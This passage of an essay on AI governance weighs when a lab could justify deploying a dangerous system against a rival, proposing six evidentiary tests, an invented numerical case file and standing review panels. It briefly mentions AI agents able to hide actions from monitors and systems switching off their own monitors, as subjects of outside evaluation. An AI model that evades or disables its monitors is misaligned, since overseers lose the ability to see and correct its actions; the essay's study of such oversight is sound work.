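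A lab would probably prefer this rule to the other two, since it could easily argue that its system "may be effective" against the rival. But nobody could opt out of a 7% chance of extinction, and revoking the authorization would achieve nothing after the system had escaped, so the low standard of proof is a poor model for AI. The rule's requirements that someone other than the manufacturer declare the emergency and that no adequate approved alternative be available are still worth copying.

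### When the lab helped start the race

Some AI companies have contributed to the race they now cite as a reason to hurry. Article 25 bars a state from pleading necessity only if it contributed substantially to the emergency. Diamond, writing about necessity pleas in pandemics, traces this bar to a general principle of law. Without the bar, a state could create an emergency and then use it as an excuse.

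Selling AI models in a market full of competitors would probably contribute too little to the threat to count against a lab. A lab that ignored warnings about its security, and so let the rival steal its best model, contributed far more and was probably negligent too. A lab that lobbied against an agreement with the rival is harder to judge, because the talks might have failed anyway. The FDA's criteria concern the threat and the product, and don't disqualify a manufacturer for what it did beforehand.

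A lab that did a lot to cause the emergency should hand over the decision about deploying its system and give up any profit from deployment, but its responsibility shouldn't settle whether anyone deploys the system. If a careless camper starts a forest fire and owns the only water truck, the people in the fire's path still need the truck, but they shouldn't let the camper decide which houses to save or charge for the water.

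### Six tests

These rules suggest six tests for the lab's case. Most of the evidence is in other hands, so the lab can't pass them alone.

| Test | Evidence that would pass | Who holds it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminence | Independent sources agree that the rival will be ready to act before safer options could work | Intelligence agencies | Analysts from a different agency |
| Decisiveness | In exercises, a comparable system defeats the defenses that matter, including nuclear ones | The armed forces and the lab | A separate military team or an ally |
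| Effectiveness | A specific plan works repeatedly against a stand-in for the rival's system and backups | The lab and the government | Experts who play the rival |
| No better option | Each alternative does worse, even in a version designed by its supporters | Several government departments | Diplomats, security engineers and legislators with clearances |
| Bounded risk | Outside evaluators agree on an upper limit for the lab's own risk | The lab | Evaluators with employee-level access |
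| Robustness | Deploying still has the lower expected loss with several pessimistic inputs at once | Whoever has the full file | A second team with its own model |

Whether the rival's capability counts as imminent should depend on how long the alternatives to deployment take. If engineers need six weeks to patch the rival's likely targets and the rival needs 20 weeks to finish its system, the lab can't yet claim that it has to deploy. If the rival needs only four weeks, the claim is much stronger.

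To set an upper limit on the lab's own risk, evaluators need access well before the system is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development and that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. A claim that the risk is below 10% is too broad to test directly, but evaluators can try to disprove a claim that the system can't switch off its own monitors.

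A complete safety case might be too much to ask. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends requiring such a project to show that its systems are safe, but accepts that a watertight case may not be possible for very advanced models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* leaves open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast. The test therefore requires only an upper limit on the risk that evaluators can defend. The lab should fail if they can't agree on a limit below the break-even risk.

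"Pessimistic" means a value that a well-informed skeptic could defend. With the worst imaginable value for every input, no lab could ever pass.

### An invented case file

Suppose a lab puts its own risk of disaster at 7% and gives no range. An official, citing one intelligence source, has told its chief executive that the rival will have a decisive capability in eight weeks. The lab therefore puts q, the chance that the rival gets the capability first if the lab waits, at 60%. It plans to use its system to disable the rival's data centers, and assumes this would stop the rival in 80% of the cases where it would otherwise win. It takes its other inputs from case A, including a fall in its own risk to 1% if it waits. The break-even risk is then about 18.5%, so the lab recommends deploying.

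This file fails all six tests. It relies on a single source for the rival's progress, and "eight weeks" could mean the end of training or readiness to attack. Nobody has run an exercise to test whether the capability would be decisive, or tested the plan against the data centers. The lab has compared full deployment only with waiting. Even with the lab's inputs, using the system for a few tasks at a 1% risk would be better than full deployment if it prevented at least 57% of the rival's victories. The 7% estimate has no upper bound.

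The recommendation also depends on optimistic inputs. Using the starting estimate and report reliability from the earlier secret-report example, a reviewer would put q at about 31%. The plan is untested, so the reviewer might assume that deploying would prevent only half of the rival's victories (s = 0.5). If there were also a 20% chance that the lab's safety argument was flawed, and a 25% risk of disaster if it was, the lab's own risk would rise to 10.6%.

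| Inputs | Lab's own risk | Break-even risk | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's file | 7% | 18.5% | Deploy |
| Lower q | 7% | 9.8% | Deploy |
| Lower q and s | 7% | 6.6% | Wait |
| Lower q, higher own risk | 10.6% | 9.8% | Wait |
| All three changes | 10.6% | 6.6% | Wait |

The lab could object that the reviewer is too optimistic about waiting, because waiting might reduce the lab's own risk only to 5%. With the lower values of q and s, this would raise the break-even risk to about 9.5%, so deploying would be better if the lab's risk were 7%, but not if it were 10.6%.

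The most valuable improvement to the evidence would be a second, equally reliable report from an independent source. That would raise q to 64% and the break-even risk to about 13%, even if deploying prevented only half of the rival's victories. Deploying at a 10.6% risk would then be better than waiting, as long as rival domination was at least about 11% as bad as a disaster. If the rival's system had a 10% chance of causing a disaster instead of 20%, domination would have to be at least about 21% as bad. Reviewers should report thresholds like these and let people who answer to the public judge how bad domination would be.

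Even the repaired file might not rule out a better alternative. If full deployment carries a 10.6% risk, narrow use at a 1% risk would be better even if it prevented only about 15% of the rival's victories. The lab would have to show that narrow use couldn't prevent even that many. It would also need the exercises, a tested plan and an upper limit from outside evaluators, and any of these could weaken its case.

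### Whether eight weeks is enough for a review

The lab could reply that the rival will have won before anyone finishes checking all this. Reviews in 2026 give some idea of how long this takes. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher examine OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

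Two people can find serious faults in three weeks, but showing that no serious faults remain takes much longer. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that covers only OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a six-person team will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their developers' control.

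Reviewers starting from scratch would probably need more than eight weeks to assess the lab's own risk alone, so they should start before an emergency. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) has a section on submissions manufacturers can make in advance. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) goes further and discusses rules that would require developers to make a safety case before development begins. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that developers in other dangerous industries keep a safety case up to date from the start of a system's development to its retirement. A panel that had followed a lab's safety case for a year could spend the eight weeks on what had changed.

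A government could set up a standing panel of AI evaluators, intelligence analysts and experts on cyberattack and nuclear weapons, all with security clearances. Representatives of allied and neutral countries could review as much of the file as secrecy allowed. The members would agree in advance on the exercises, the number of independent sources and the upper limit on the lab's risk. They would also need a rule for reviews that weren't finished in time. A safer default would be to allow only uses that the panel had already cleared, such as patching software under close supervision, because a lab could gain by submitting its file late if an unfinished review counted as permission.

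Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a useful model for giving evaluators access to a lab. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block METR's findings, though it can ask METR to remove narrow kinds of information, such as customer data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

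OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage employees who had doubts about a rushed deployment from talking to Apollo.

Neither company's evaluators could settle whether the rival was close, because that would require secret intelligence. Six American companies have also signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models. The milestones in the article cover the companies' own systems and controls, so the government would still have to arrange a check on claims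 about a rival.

### Writing to the standard

A lab that knows the tests can also prepare a file that passes them without making deployment any less dangerous. It might keep looking for intelligence sources until two agreed, design a weak version of each alternative, or train its system on exercises similar to the panel's.

Adversarial review would make this harder. The panel could pay a second team to argue against deployment, give that team the same access as the lab's staff, and keep some of the exercises secret. It could also plant faults to test whether the lab's auditors find them. None of this would help much if the lab and the government both wanted to deploy and had chosen reviewers who agreed with them.

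Publishing the file later would give people another reason to be honest. If a lab used a misleading file to justify deploying a system with a 7% risk of disaster, there would be a 93% chance of no disaster, and investigators could then find out what the lab had left out. The government would have to set the publication date in advance and let someone outside the lab approve any deletions. In the July pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. A lab or government that gained a decisive capability might also be powerful enough to keep the file secret, so later disclosure is a weak deterrent in the case that matters most.

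### Whether any evidence should be enough

Some people would reject the tests because they believe no evidence could justify a company in risking everyone's lives. One reason is that the people at risk have not consented. Another is the spiral described earlier, in which each side's preparations give the other an argument for deploying. A complete ban on both sides would prevent that spiral.

However, an absolute ban could be disastrous if the rival ignored it, because it would forbid deployment even if deploying were the only way to cut the chance of extinction from 50% to 7%. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Commentary on §703-302* quotes the argument that if necessity can't excuse an act when disaster is otherwise highly probable, it can never excuse anything.

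An absolute ban makes more sense for a lab acting alone. The lab might really face that choice, but it would be much more likely to have misread the evidence, and nobody could tell which in time. A government with a standing panel has a better chance of telling a real case from a mistaken one, so it could reasonably allow an exception, even if no lab ever qualified for it.

### Whether a standard could bind a head of state

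Others think the decision belongs to the president, who can act on secret information and isn't bound by a panel's tests. American law partly supports this view. Under the U.S. Code, the officials in charge have discretion over whether to authorize medical products in an emergency, and the rules don't impair the president's authority as commander in chief. A president can also order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval.

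The usual reason for giving one person control of nuclear weapons is that a president might have only minutes to respond to an attack. But eight weeks is enough time to consult a panel, and a president who ignored its findings would at least know which tests the lab had failed. Under international law, a state that pleads necessity also isn't the sole judge of whether its plea is valid, although a court would probably rule too late to stop a deployment.

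A president's permission also wouldn't require the lab to deploy. The medical rules explicitly give officials no power to make anyone carry out an activity that an emergency authorization allows. A president might find other legal powers to compel the lab, but would still need its engineers to run the system. If the panel had found that the file failed, the engineers would have a much stronger reason to refuse than their own doubts.
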